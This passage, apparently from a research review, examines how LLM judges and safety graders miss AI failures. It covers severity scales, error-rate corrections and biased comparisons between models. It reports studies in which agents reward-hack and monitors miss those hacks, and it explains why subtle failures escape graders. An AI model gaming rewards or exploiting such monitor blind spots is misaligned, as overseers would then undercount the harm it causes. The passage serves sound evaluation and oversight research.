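**Surface cues.** A grader that relies on the wording of an output will miss harm expressed in harmless-looking language. The rewriting experiment by Eiras and colleagues tested this most directly, because it changed the style and kept the harm. Pan and colleagues found the reverse error, false alarms, in an automatic hate-speech classifier. Reviewers examined a small group of responses whose hate scores had risen most after training, and judged 61% to be arguments against hate, 22% neutral mentions and only 8% hateful. After a language model reworded the responses, the share that the classifier flagged fell from 68% to 46%. The classifier was apparently reacting to the names of groups and to quotations of claims the responses rejected. A grader that depends on such words is also likely to pass a hateful response that avoids them.

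Experiments also support the explanation that graders miss failures because they lack context. In *Terminal Wrench*, removing the agent's commentary cut detections by nearly half. Pan and colleagues' audit used the correct answer to the question that the model was explaining. When they replaced it with a model's predicted answer, the audit's sensitivity fell from 81% to 69%. The share of flags that were correct also fell, from 72% to 58%, so the audit had not simply become less strict. Other cases can also serve as context. GPT-5.2's score in Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare sessions, and graders named the kind of hack more accurately when more of the sessions in the group were clean.

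More context doesn't help if the grader barely uses it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they generally didn't change a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe. Chehbouni and colleagues cite similar findings from research on writing quality, where language models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

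Graders may also miss some reward hacks because they apply the wrong criteria for failure. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 sessions for each grader, along with the grader's stated reasons. Graders often passed a hack because the user in the session had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about taking a shortcut. They also tended to treat hacks as poor engineering, and a more explicit prompt did not correct this. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a grader's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict. Better models may make this mistake less often, since *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports that a more capable monitor is better at separating reward hacking from honest failure.

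A grader could plausibly miss dangerous technical advice or a local fraud scheme because it doesn't know enough about the subject. The experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* caught harm that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, but they might have done so because they read more carefully or applied a stricter standard, not because they knew more. None of the experiments described above varied the grader's knowledge while keeping the rest of the task the same.

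**Limited training data.** None of these studies varied how many examples of a kind of harm were in the grader's training data. The grader in *SARSteer*, which was trained on human verdicts about similar tasks, missed very little, while DeepSeek-Chat, a general model, missed more. This is consistent with graders missing more when they have fewer relevant training examples, but DeepSeek-Chat was also tested on less obvious harms, which could also explain the difference.

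A grader that shares training data with the model under test might have a related blind spot. In a second check on 150 responses, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4o. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's responses safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. If the sample contained 50 responses from each model, that difference is only four responses. Claude Opus 4.5 also did badly at finding the hacks that it had generated for Deshpande and colleagues. In *Terminal Wrench*, however, the GPT-5.4 monitor detected GPT-5.4's own hacks most easily.

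## Whether the most severe failures are missed most

The severity of a failure is how much damage it does if someone acts on it. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* notes that severe disease is generally easier to diagnose than mild disease. Medicine therefore often treats severity and ease of detection as one scale. The link between them often has a physical cause. For example, a growing tumour does more damage and also tends to release more of the protein that a blood test measures.

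The severity of an AI output has no comparable link to how easy it is to recognise. An explicit death threat and a crude insult are equally easy to recognise, but the threat is severe and the insult usually does much less damage. A correct technical detail that helps someone finish a weapon, a subtle flaw in code, or a wrong drug dose given in a calm tone can also be severe, yet a reader without the right training may not notice the harm.

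Some medical researchers define severity purely by what would happen to the patient, regardless of how alarming a recommendation sounds. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of how models respond to doctors' mistakes, clinicians rated wrong recommendations on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm to death.

### Reasons to expect either result

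Graders might miss severe failures more often because they have seen few of them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) classified a language model's errors by their likely effect on patients. The percentages fit 147 errors, of which 71 would have done no harm, 64 mild harm, 11 moderate harm and one potentially severe harm. In the potentially severe case, the model recommended stopping a heart drug immediately without understanding why the patient was taking it. At that rate, a validation set would need about 4,400 failures to include 30 severe ones. Severe errors may be more common in emergency care, since routine medication reviews offer fewer chances to cause serious harm.

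Recognising a severe failure can also take expertise or specialised tools. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked language models to design toxin-like proteins. A reader can see that a model has complied but not whether its sequence would work, so the researchers checked compliance, biological plausibility and predicted toxicity in turn. A grader that checked only compliance would treat a useless sequence and a dangerous one alike.

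A new kind of harm may also fall outside the grader's rules and training examples. Some judges refuse to grade dangerous material. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, kept a safety-trained judge out of its main results because the judge might refuse to assess sensitive content. An evaluator who counted such refusals as "harmless" could miss some of the worst outputs.

However, developers have good reason to write rules and collect training examples for the gravest harms first. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) examined WildGuard's training data and found that most of it seemed to belong in the top two of their four severity levels. More damaging responses also often contain more detail, which gives a grader more to detect. Step-by-step instructions for a crime, for example, are more useful to a criminal than a vague discussion of it, and easier to recognise.

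### Detection by severity level

Yin and colleagues provide the most direct test. They had language models rewrite harmful responses to fit each severity level, and human annotators checked the results. The test set has 988 responses. The table gives the percentage that each grader flagged as harmful.

| Grader | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |
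| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

All six graders missed far fewer failures at levels 3 and 4 than at levels 1 and 2. This is weaker evidence than it appears that graders miss severe failures less often, because the scale measures how conspicuous the harm is as well as how much damage it does. A response can reach a higher level because it harms a group instead of one person, but also because it is graphic, openly endorses harm or is harmful regardless of context. The last three make the harm easier to see.

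The results for level 1 also depend partly on what counts as unsafe. Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of the data used to train their own grader to separate safe from unsafe responses, because other safety policies might consider them safe. The other graders may have passed many level 1 responses for the same reason.

From level 3 to level 4, detection rises slightly for two graders and falls for the other four, by nearly eight points for Llama Guard 2 and by less than three for the rest. In the rubric for invasions of privacy, the harm spreads from an individual to a group at this step, so the damage clearly increases. The best graders had little room to improve, and the smaller drops could be due to chance. Still, the table provides little evidence that graders catch the most severe failures more easily than those one level below.

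*ReasoningShield* (2025), a grader for the reasoning that models write before they answer, had an F1 of 91.9% for harmful reasoning and 82.4% for a middle category, "potentially harmful". A middle category is harder to grade because a grader can err in both directions. When this grader wrongly called potentially harmful material safe, it often involved deception or misinformation that required outside knowledge to recognise. This fits the argument about expertise, though it concerns the less severe category.

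Other severity scales also give higher scores to more obvious harm. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) instructs its judge to give 3 out of 5 to a response that is "not overtly harmful" but leaves out important safety information, and 5 to "clearly dangerous" advice. An omission that could kill a patient might therefore score only 3. In the scale that Pan and colleagues used for explanations about demographic groups, the top level requires explicit content such as slurs or threats. On scales like these, severe failures will be easier to detect partly by definition.

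Pan and colleagues also compared their grader's severity ratings with those of human reviewers. For failures that the reviewers had identified, the ratings matched exactly in 68.6% of cases and came within one level in 92.2%. The most common disagreement was a "severe" rating from the grader and a "moderate" one from the reviewers. These percentages are consistent with 70 and 94 of the audit's 102 failures, but the grader had passed 20 of those 102 as no worse than before, and the paper doesn't explain how they entered the comparison. It also doesn't give the reviewers' severity ratings for the 20 misses, so the audit can't show whether the grader missed severe failures more often. Missed failures add nothing to an estimate of damage, and rating the flagged ones too severely does not make up for that omission.

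Even when physicians rate the severity of an action by its consequences, the rule for settling disagreements can affect the label. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), three physicians rated each possible medical action, and the benchmark lowered a severe rating by one level unless it was unanimous. If only the relevant specialist recognised a grave danger, the final label could understate it.

### Experts and automatic graders

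In mental health conversations, the danger to a user can be more obvious than the AI's failure to respond safely. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three language models grade 3,000 AI messages from simulated conversations. The judges agreed well on whether a user was in crisis, and their errors tended to be false alarms. They agreed much less on whether the AI had responded safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of the responses during crises as failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7%. Gemini rated one response as exemplary even though the user had the means of self-harm at hand.

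A psychologist rated 173 of the messages, and Gemini's scores for handling a crisis averaged almost two points higher than the psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5. This suggests that Gemini was too lenient, not that Claude was too strict. But the ratings came from only one psychologist, who had helped design the rubric, and Keeman and Keeman were developing their own grader.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement. Its GPT-4o judge matched the consensus of clinicians on 94.2% of items across 151 conversations. The judge did worse when rating how much danger the user was in, matching the consensus 82.5% of the time overall and 77.5% for suicide risk. Pairs of clinicians agreed less often on these ratings (75.3% and 65.7%), but this doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician. A consensus reduces the effect of individual errors, so a single clinician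 would probably match it more often than they match a colleague.

The judge matched the clinicians on every item about the AI's clinical judgment. However, the systems on the leaderboard averaged 99.8 out of 100 on this part of the test. If the 151 conversations were similar, they contained few failures for the judge to miss.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that automatic graders can catch dangerous advice. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, studied answers that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough information. Three physicians reviewed a sample chosen without reference to the judge's verdicts, which avoids the verification bias described earlier. The judge caught all seven answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but with only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for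 its sensitivity extends down to 59%. It also wrongly flagged about 45% of the acceptable answers. Its instructions described exactly what kind of failure to look for, and evaluators can't write such instructions for dangers nobody has thought of.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) likewise reports a sensitivity of 91.5% to 95.2% for a judge of counselling dialogues, measured against two experts. The judge's overall agreement with the experts was only fair (a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39). The benchmark counted anything the judge rated 2 or higher out of 5 as harmful, and this low threshold may explain both results.

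Automatic graders can be stricter or more lenient than experts. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of language models tended to be stricter than clinicians, and agreement was lowest on clinical safety. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2026) compared four judges with experts and found the judges' ratings systematically too generous. Experts' standards also differ. Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* describes three clinical approaches to safety that researchers consider too incompatible to average.

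A grader may also detect an error without identifying how serious it is. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), automatic marking of answers as right or wrong agreed with clinicians in 155 of 158 cases. The clinicians placed 38.2% of the outputs in the worst category of harm and judged another 46.1% to be wrong but of low or moderate harm. The automatic marking does not distinguish between these levels of harm.

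The results in biology are mixed. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts of models' defences and 50 responses for harmfulness. The experts did not know which model had produced each item or how the AI judge had scored it. On the defence transcripts, the judge understated the danger most in the cases the experts considered most unsafe, but its harmfulness scores were closest to the experts' for the most harmful responses.

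A judge that tends to give high scores could produce both findings, even though they seem to conflict. If the scales stop at 100, its scores can't be much higher than the experts' on a very safe defence or a very harmful response, but they can be on an unsafe defence or a mild response. The results may therefore reflect the judge's tendency to score high more than which dangers it can detect.

The automatic grader in *BioDisclose* caught 91.1% of responses that revealed serious technical information, according to labels from two annotators. The researchers selected the 250 labeled responses partly by the grader's predictions, so its sensitivity across all responses could be different. Still, the result suggests that an automatic grader can sometimes detect technical content.

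There is very little direct evidence on whether graders miss the most severe failures most often. Yin and colleagues report detection at each level of severity, but their scale counts conspicuousness as part of severity. The comparisons with experts don't report the miss rate at each level of damage or test inconspicuous security flaws in code. Most also have no lay reviewers, so they can't show how much expertise helps a human grader. Graders probably catch a larger share of severe failures than of mild ones when severity is visible in the text. It is unknown whether they catch a larger or smaller share when only an expert would notice the harm.

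### From failures to damage

The link between severity and conspicuousness matters because an accurate count of failures can still give a poor estimate of damage. Let h be the damage that a failure does and s the probability that the grader catches it. With E again standing for the average over all failures, the share of the damage that the grader catches is

Damage-weighted sensitivity = E[hs] / E[h] = E[s] + Cov(h, s) / E[h]

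The covariance Cov(h, s) is negative if the more damaging failures tend to be harder to catch. The share of damage caught is then lower than the share of failures caught.

In the earlier example, the grader catches 38 of 40 blatant failures and 18 of 60 subtle ones. The evaluator believes the grader's sensitivity is 88.5%, and so divides the damage found by 0.885 to allow for misses. In the table, each failure causes one unit of damage unless the first column states otherwise.

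| Damage per failure | True damage | Damage found | Corrected estimate | Share of true damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 100 | 56 | 63 | 63% |
| Subtle failures do ten times as much | 640 | 218 | 246 | 38% |
| Blatant failures do ten times as much | 460 | 398 | 450 | 98% |

The evaluator estimates 63 failures in every row, but the corrected estimate covers only 38% of the damage when subtle failures are worse, compared with 98% when blatant failures are worse. The 98% is largely luck, because the grader catches 86.5% of the damage in that case, close to the 88.5% the evaluator assumed.

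Using the grader's real sensitivity of 56% would correct the estimated number of failures but not the estimated damage. The damage estimate would be 39% too low if subtle failures were ten times as harmful as blatant ones, and about 55% too high if blatant failures were ten times as harmful as subtle ones.

A single catastrophic failure makes the estimate even less reliable. Suppose one of the subtle failures does as much damage as 1,000 ordinary ones. The grader has a 70% chance of missing it, in which case the evaluator's corrected estimate will cover only about 6% of the total damage. Dividing by 56% instead would raise that share to 9%.

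## Why a corrected failure rate can stay too low

Dividing the number of flagged failures by the grader's sensitivity, as in the examples so far, is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Evaluators now use it to estimate the share of outputs that are harmful from the share that a grader flags.

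Let θ be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity and c its specificity. The grader flags the failures it catches, which make up sθ of all outputs, and some harmless outputs, which make up (1 − c)(1 − θ). The flagged rate p is the sum of the two:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In *SARSteer*, the judge flagged 45.2% of responses, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. The formula gives a corrected rate of 37.2%, or 186 of 500, exactly the number of harmful responses the reviewers found. This match is guaranteed because both error rates come from the same 500 responses. The correction becomes a real estimate only when an evaluator measures the error rates on one set of outputs and applies them to another, and its accuracy then depends on how the case mix differs between the two sets.

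The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The judge in *BenchShield* flagged clean runs more often than hacked ones, so its J was negative. With a negative J, a higher flagged rate would produce a lower corrected estimate of hacking.

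### Seven of the 44 missed failures

In the running example, the grader flags 56 of the 100 failures among 10,000 outputs. If it never flags a harmless output, c is 1 and the formula reduces to p / s. The evaluator uses the 88.5% sensitivity measured on a validation set of mostly blatant failures and gets 0.0056 / 0.885 = 0.0063, or 63 failures. The correction accounts for only 7 of the 44 missed failures, so the estimate is still 37 too low.

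When specificity is perfect, the corrected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the real sensitivity and divided by the assumed sensitivity. Here the real sensitivity is 0.56 and the assumed sensitivity is 0.885, so the corrected rate is 63% of the true rate. The estimate would be 37% too low however often the system failed.

Failures that the grader never catches have no effect on the estimate. If the system produced another 50 of them, the grader would still flag 56 outputs and the evaluator would still report 63 failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, describes an extreme case in which the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had nothing to scale up. Where the judge did flag something, its low sensitivity (about 20%) made the correction very large, so a flagged rate of 10% implied a true defect rate between 29% and 56%.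 That range is only a rough illustration, because the 20% is a share of the kinds of defect, while the flagged rate is a share of conversation turns.

### What has to stay the same

Lee and colleagues state the assumption behind the correction exactly. The distribution of the judge's verdict, given the true label, must be the same in the test data and the validation data:

Pr(verdict | true label) in the test data = Pr(verdict | true label) in the validation data

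Error rates measured on one set of outputs apply to another only if the harm grader flags the same share of failures in both sets, and the same share of harmless outputs. The proportion of failures can differ. An evaluator can measure the error rates on a set that is half harmful and apply them to a system that fails 1% of the time, as long as any change in the mix of cases doesn't alter those shares.

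Lee and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased under "distribution shift", which could suggest that it handles more kinds of shift than it does. Neither of their experiments changed the kinds of error the judge had to detect. In their simulation, half the answers in the test data were correct, while the share in the validation data varied from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed accurate and the alternatives they compared it with did not, but the simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets. Their test on real data used human votes between pairs of chatbot responses. They split the pairs at random into 90% test and 10% validation data, so the case mix differed only by chance.

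Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could make the assumption false. In an appendix, they suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. In our example, reviewers could sort the 56 flagged failures into 38 blatant and 18 subtle ones. Dividing each count by the grader's detection rate for that group gives 38 / 0.95 = 40 blatant failures and 18 / 0.30 = 60 subtle ones, which add up to the correct total of 100.

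The grader's 30% sensitivity to subtle failures is hard to estimate precisely because the validation set contains so few of them. If it contained 200 failures, only 20 would be subtle, and the grader would catch about 6 of those. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 15% to 52%, so the 18 subtle failures flagged in use could represent a total of anywhere from 35 to 120. An evaluator can still detect that the mix has changed by sorting the flagged failures by subtlety, since subtle ones make up 3% of those the grader caught in the validation set and 32% of those it caught in use.

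Researchers sometimes have to rely on the assumption without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers made similar points. The validation set contained no pairs of points from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates also applied to such pairs, which they call plausible but untested. Their confidence intervals account for chance variation in the measured error rates, but not for the possibility that the rates differ for these pairs.

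The assumption sometimes fails. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adjusted a judge's scores using responses from one system, then checked the adjustment on others. It held for three of them, but the adjusted scores were too high for a system they had deliberately made unhelpful.

More data does not solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator measured the 88.5% sensitivity on 200 failures and knows that specificity is perfect. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 80 failures per 10,000 outputs, which excludes the true figure of 100. With a hundred times as many outputs and validation failures, the interval would narrow to between 62 and 65. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about its own correction.

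### The size of the error

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how far the corrected rate will be from the truth as the samples grow. They treat an agent's success as the positive case, but the formula keeps the same form when failure is the positive case. Let s₀ and c₀ be the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the validation set, and s and c the real values on the new outputs. An evaluator who puts the validation figures into the correction gets

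Corrected rate = [sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ) + c₀ − 1] / (s₀ + c₀ − 1)

Subtracting the true rate θ leaves the error:

Error = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(c₀ − c)] / (s₀ + c₀ − 1)

In the example, both specificities are 1, so the second term is zero. The error is 0.01 × (0.56 − 0.885) / 0.885 = −0.0037, an undercount of 37 failures per 10,000 outputs, which matches the earlier calculation.

The theorem assumes that the grader treats similar records the same way, whichever agent produced them, so the error comes entirely from a change in the mix of records. Ameur and colleagues also show that the gap in sensitivity, s − s₀, equals the covariance, over the failures in the validation set, between the grader's sensitivity to each kind of failure and how much more common that kind is in the new data. The grader tends to miss subtle failures, which are six times as common among the real failures as in our validation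 set, so the covariance is negative (−0.325).

A majority vote over several runs of the judge can have the same drawback as averaging repeated scores. Ameur and colleagues point out that it can make the error larger or smaller. In our example, a majority of three independent runs would catch 99% of blatant failures but only 22% of subtle ones. The assumed sensitivity would rise to 91.5%, the grader would flag 53 failures, and the corrected estimate would fall from 63 to 58.

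Ameur and colleagues simulated the evaluation of four agents 250 times to see how large the error could become. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, which ruled out noise from a small validation set. The corrected success rate of one agent was still wrong by an average of 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. With error rates specific to each kind of record, the mean absolute error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 1.8. The simulation shows that the error can be very large, but it doesn't show that this is usual, because the benchmark was partly synthetic and Ameur and colleagues say they still need to test real agents with live judges.

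Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of agents that use websites. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis and caution that length alone may not have caused the drop.

With failure as the positive case, these figures show a fall in specificity, because the judges were wrongly marking long successful runs as failures. The analysis shows that a judge's error rates can vary greatly within one benchmark, but not that judges miss more failures when the record is long. Correcting each agent's success rate using error rates from the other agents gave results ranging from 9.7 percentage points too high to 18.6 too low. For the agent whose success rate came out 18.6 points too low, the corrected failure rate was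 too high.

### When the estimate is too high

False alarms can push a corrected failure rate above the true one. Suppose the harmless outputs in the validation set are all plainly harmless, and the grader flags none of them. In use, some harmless outputs discuss dangerous topics, and the grader's real specificity is 99.5%. It wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, bringing the total to about 106 flags. The evaluator still assumes perfect specificity, divides the total by the estimated sensitivity of 0.885, and gets about 119 failures, which is further from the true number than the uncorrected count of 106.

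The error formula shows that the overstated sensitivity lowers the estimate by 37 failures and the unnoticed false alarms raise it by 56. If the grader raised about 33 false alarms, the two errors would cancel and the evaluator would get the correct count of 100 by chance.

| Blatant share of the failures in the validation set | Assumed sensitivity | Estimate with no false alarms | Estimate with 50 unnoticed false alarms |
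| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 59 | 111 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 63 | 119 |
| 40% (the real mix) | 56% | 100 | 188 |
| 20% | 43% | 130 | 245 |

The true number is 100 throughout the table. An evaluator who uses the correct sensitivity but overlooks the false alarms gets an estimate of 188, much worse than the 119 from the wrong sensitivity. In the last row, the validation failures are harder to detect than the real ones, as they might be if experts had looked for subtle harm.

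*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the effect of false alarms grows as violations become rarer, while the share of violations a labeller misses has the same proportional effect at every violation rate. Suppose our system produced only 10 failures in the same mix, and the grader's specificity was 99.5%. The grader would catch 5 or 6 of the failures and raise 50 false alarms, or about 56 flags in total. Dividing by 0.885 would again give a corrected estimate of 63, so an evaluator couldn't tell from that estimate whether the system had failed 100 times or 10.

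Reading the flagged outputs would show which case applied, since all 56 would be real failures in one and only 5 or 6 in the other. But removing false alarms does not recover the failures the grader missed. In the example with 106 flags, an evaluator who checked every flag and kept only the 56 real failures would lower the estimate from 119, which is 19 too high, to 63, which is 37 too low.

Showing that a false alarm rate is low takes many harmless examples. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting objects with laser sensors, gives the minimum number of independent, error-free trials needed to show that an error rate is below α. At 95% confidence, this number is about 3 / α, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless outputs, an evaluator would need about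 600 harmless examples with no false alarms, and the examples would have to resemble the harmless outputs in use.

Lee and colleagues offer a rule for dividing a labelling budget between failures and harmless outputs to make the confidence interval as short as possible. With a flagged rate of about 1%, an assumed sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, the rule assigns roughly 20 harmless outputs to every failure. This is sensible if the error rates carry over to the new data, but it leaves few failures for detecting whether sensitivity varies from one kind of failure to another.

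Harmless validation cases can also be too difficult. If the evaluator used them to estimate a specificity of 99% when the true value was 100%, the formula would subtract 100 expected false alarms from 56 flags and return −50 failures. Sampling noise can also make the corrected rate negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

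Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. They applied the correction to each judge's accuracy overall and on four kinds of error, and 30 of the 35 corrected figures were above 100%, which is impossible. In 28 cases the whole confidence interval lay above 100%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For GPT-4o-mini, an accuracy of 95% on answers that left out an important qualification became 174%. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to applying error rates from the full set to easier subsets.

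That would be the reverse of our example, in which the error rates came from easier failures. But easier subsets can't explain everything, because the corrected overall accuracy, calculated from the full set, also exceeded 100% for five of the seven judges. The formula requires the rate at which a judge gives a particular verdict, but Li and colleagues entered the rate at which its verdicts were correct. Their results are therefore a clear example of overcorrection, but only partly of spectrum bias. Li and colleagues treat the corrected values as a diagnostic and base their conclusions on the uncorrected accuracies.

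### Labelling a random sample of the graded outputs

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to carry sensitivity from one set to another. Evaluators grade all the outputs, have people label a random sample of the same outputs, and use the sample to estimate the grader's average error. In the form that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe, the estimate is

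Failure rate = flagged rate among all outputs + (missed failures − false alarms) / number of labelled outputs

where the misses and false alarms are those in the labelled sample. Because the sample is random, it contains blatant and subtle failures in their real proportions on average, and the evaluator doesn't need to know what those proportions are. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

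The corrected estimate is noisy when failures are rare. If reviewers label 500 of our 10,000 outputs, the sample will contain about five failures, of which the grader missed about two. Each miss in the sample represents 20 among all the outputs, so finding two adds 40 to the 56 failures already counted, for an estimate of 96. Finding four gives 136. There is roughly a 10% chance that the sample contains no misses and the estimate stays at 56.

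The formulas from Chen and colleagues give a standard error of about 31 failures for this design. The new estimate is right on average, whereas the old one was reliably too low, but it could easily be off by a third. If the evaluator instead used the same 500 labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity for the Rogan–Gladen correction, the standard error would be about 42 failures, though that figure is rough because the formula is designed for large samples and there are only five failures. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Even with 2,000 labels, the standard error of prediction-powered inference would be about 17 failures.

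Prediction-powered inference loses its advantage if the labels come from a separate validation set. Suppose half of that set is harmful and 90% of its failures are blatant. The grader misses 11.5% of the failures, or 5.75% of the set. Adding 5.75% to the flagged rate of 0.56% gives 631 failures instead of 100. Rogan–Gladen gives 63 with the same set, because it doesn't assume that failures are as common in the evaluation as in the validation set. The better method therefore depends on how the evaluator obtained the labels, which is why *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* did not use its separate audit for prediction-powered inference.

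A random sample also can't correct for harm that the reviewers overlook. With one reviewer per output, as in the earlier example, the estimate will centre on the 74 failures that the reviewer would recognise.

### Upper limits

Developers may want an upper limit on the failure rate more than a best estimate, especially when the grader finds nothing. Suppose it flags none of 10,000 independent outputs. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the flagged rate is below 3 in 10,000. To get a limit on the failure rate, the evaluator must divide that limit by the grader's sensitivity.

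If the grader flags none of 10,000 outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.4 per 10,000 with the assumed sensitivity of 88.5%. The limit is 5.4 with the real sensitivity of 56%, and 10 if all the remaining failures are subtle. A cautious evaluator might use the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity, which is about 83% if the validation set contained 200 failures. This raises the limit only to 3.6, because the interval reflects uncertainty about sensitivity to the mostly blatant failures in that set. If the grader never catches a certain kind of failure, the lack of flags sets no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

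## Comparing models whose failures differ in kind

Developers often use a grader to decide whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces. The grader's errors largely cancel in this comparison if it misses the same share of each model's failures. But if the new model fails in less obvious ways, the grader will miss a larger share of its failures, and the new model will look safer than it is.

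### Differential misclassification

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to compare disease in two groups of people. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification of a disease non-differential when people in both groups are equally likely to get a wrong result, and differential when the probability differs between the groups. In a comparison of AI models, each model corresponds to a group and a failure corresponds to the disease.

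Non-differential error usually makes the models look more alike. Suppose one model produces 100 failures in 10,000 outputs, another produces 90, and the grader catches 56% of the failures from each. With no false alarms, it flags about 56 outputs from the first and 50 from the second, which preserves the 10% difference. If it also flags 0.5% of the harmless outputs, the totals are about 106 and 100, and the difference shrinks to about 5%.

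Differential error can exaggerate, hide or reverse a difference between models. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, a paper on medical database studies, assumes in its formulas that both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, but advises researchers to justify that assumption in real studies.

### An old model and a new one

Suppose that in 10,000 outputs each, an old model produces 80 blatant failures and 20 subtle ones, and a new model produces 20 blatant failures and 70 subtle ones. The grader from the earlier example catches 95% of blatant failures and 30% of subtle ones, and raises no false alarms.

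| | Old model | New model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant failures | 80 | 20 | −75% |
| Subtle failures | 20 | 70 | +250% |
| All failures | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Failures flagged | 82 | 40 | −51% |
| Failures missed | 18 | 50 | +178% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 44% | |
| Estimate, dividing both counts by 88.5% | 93 | 45 | −51% |

The developer sees flags fall by half, although failures have fallen by only a tenth. Dividing both flag counts by the same sensitivity doesn't correct this, because any single figure cancels when we compare the results, even a perfectly accurate average over both models' failures. If the developer also uses the grader to block harmful outputs, the number of harmful outputs that reach users rises from 18 to 50.

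The comparison can even rank the models in the wrong order. If the new model produced 100 subtle failures instead of 70, it would have 120 failures in total, 20% more than the old model, but the grader would flag 49 of them, 40% fewer than it flagged for the old model. A change towards blatant failures would make the new model look worse than it is.

In this example, the grader catches each kind of failure at the same rate whichever model produced it, so hiding the models' names wouldn't change the results. Its error is non-differential within each kind of failure but differential overall, because the two models produce different mixes of failures.

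### How training can change the mix

Suppose the developer repairs every failure that the grader flags in the old model. This removes 76 blatant failures and 6 subtle ones, leaving 4 blatant and 14 subtle. The model is safer, but the grader's expected sensitivity falls to 44% on the remaining failures, if it has a fresh chance of catching each one. A grader that always gives the same verdict on the same output would flag none of them, and the developer might conclude that the model no longer fails.

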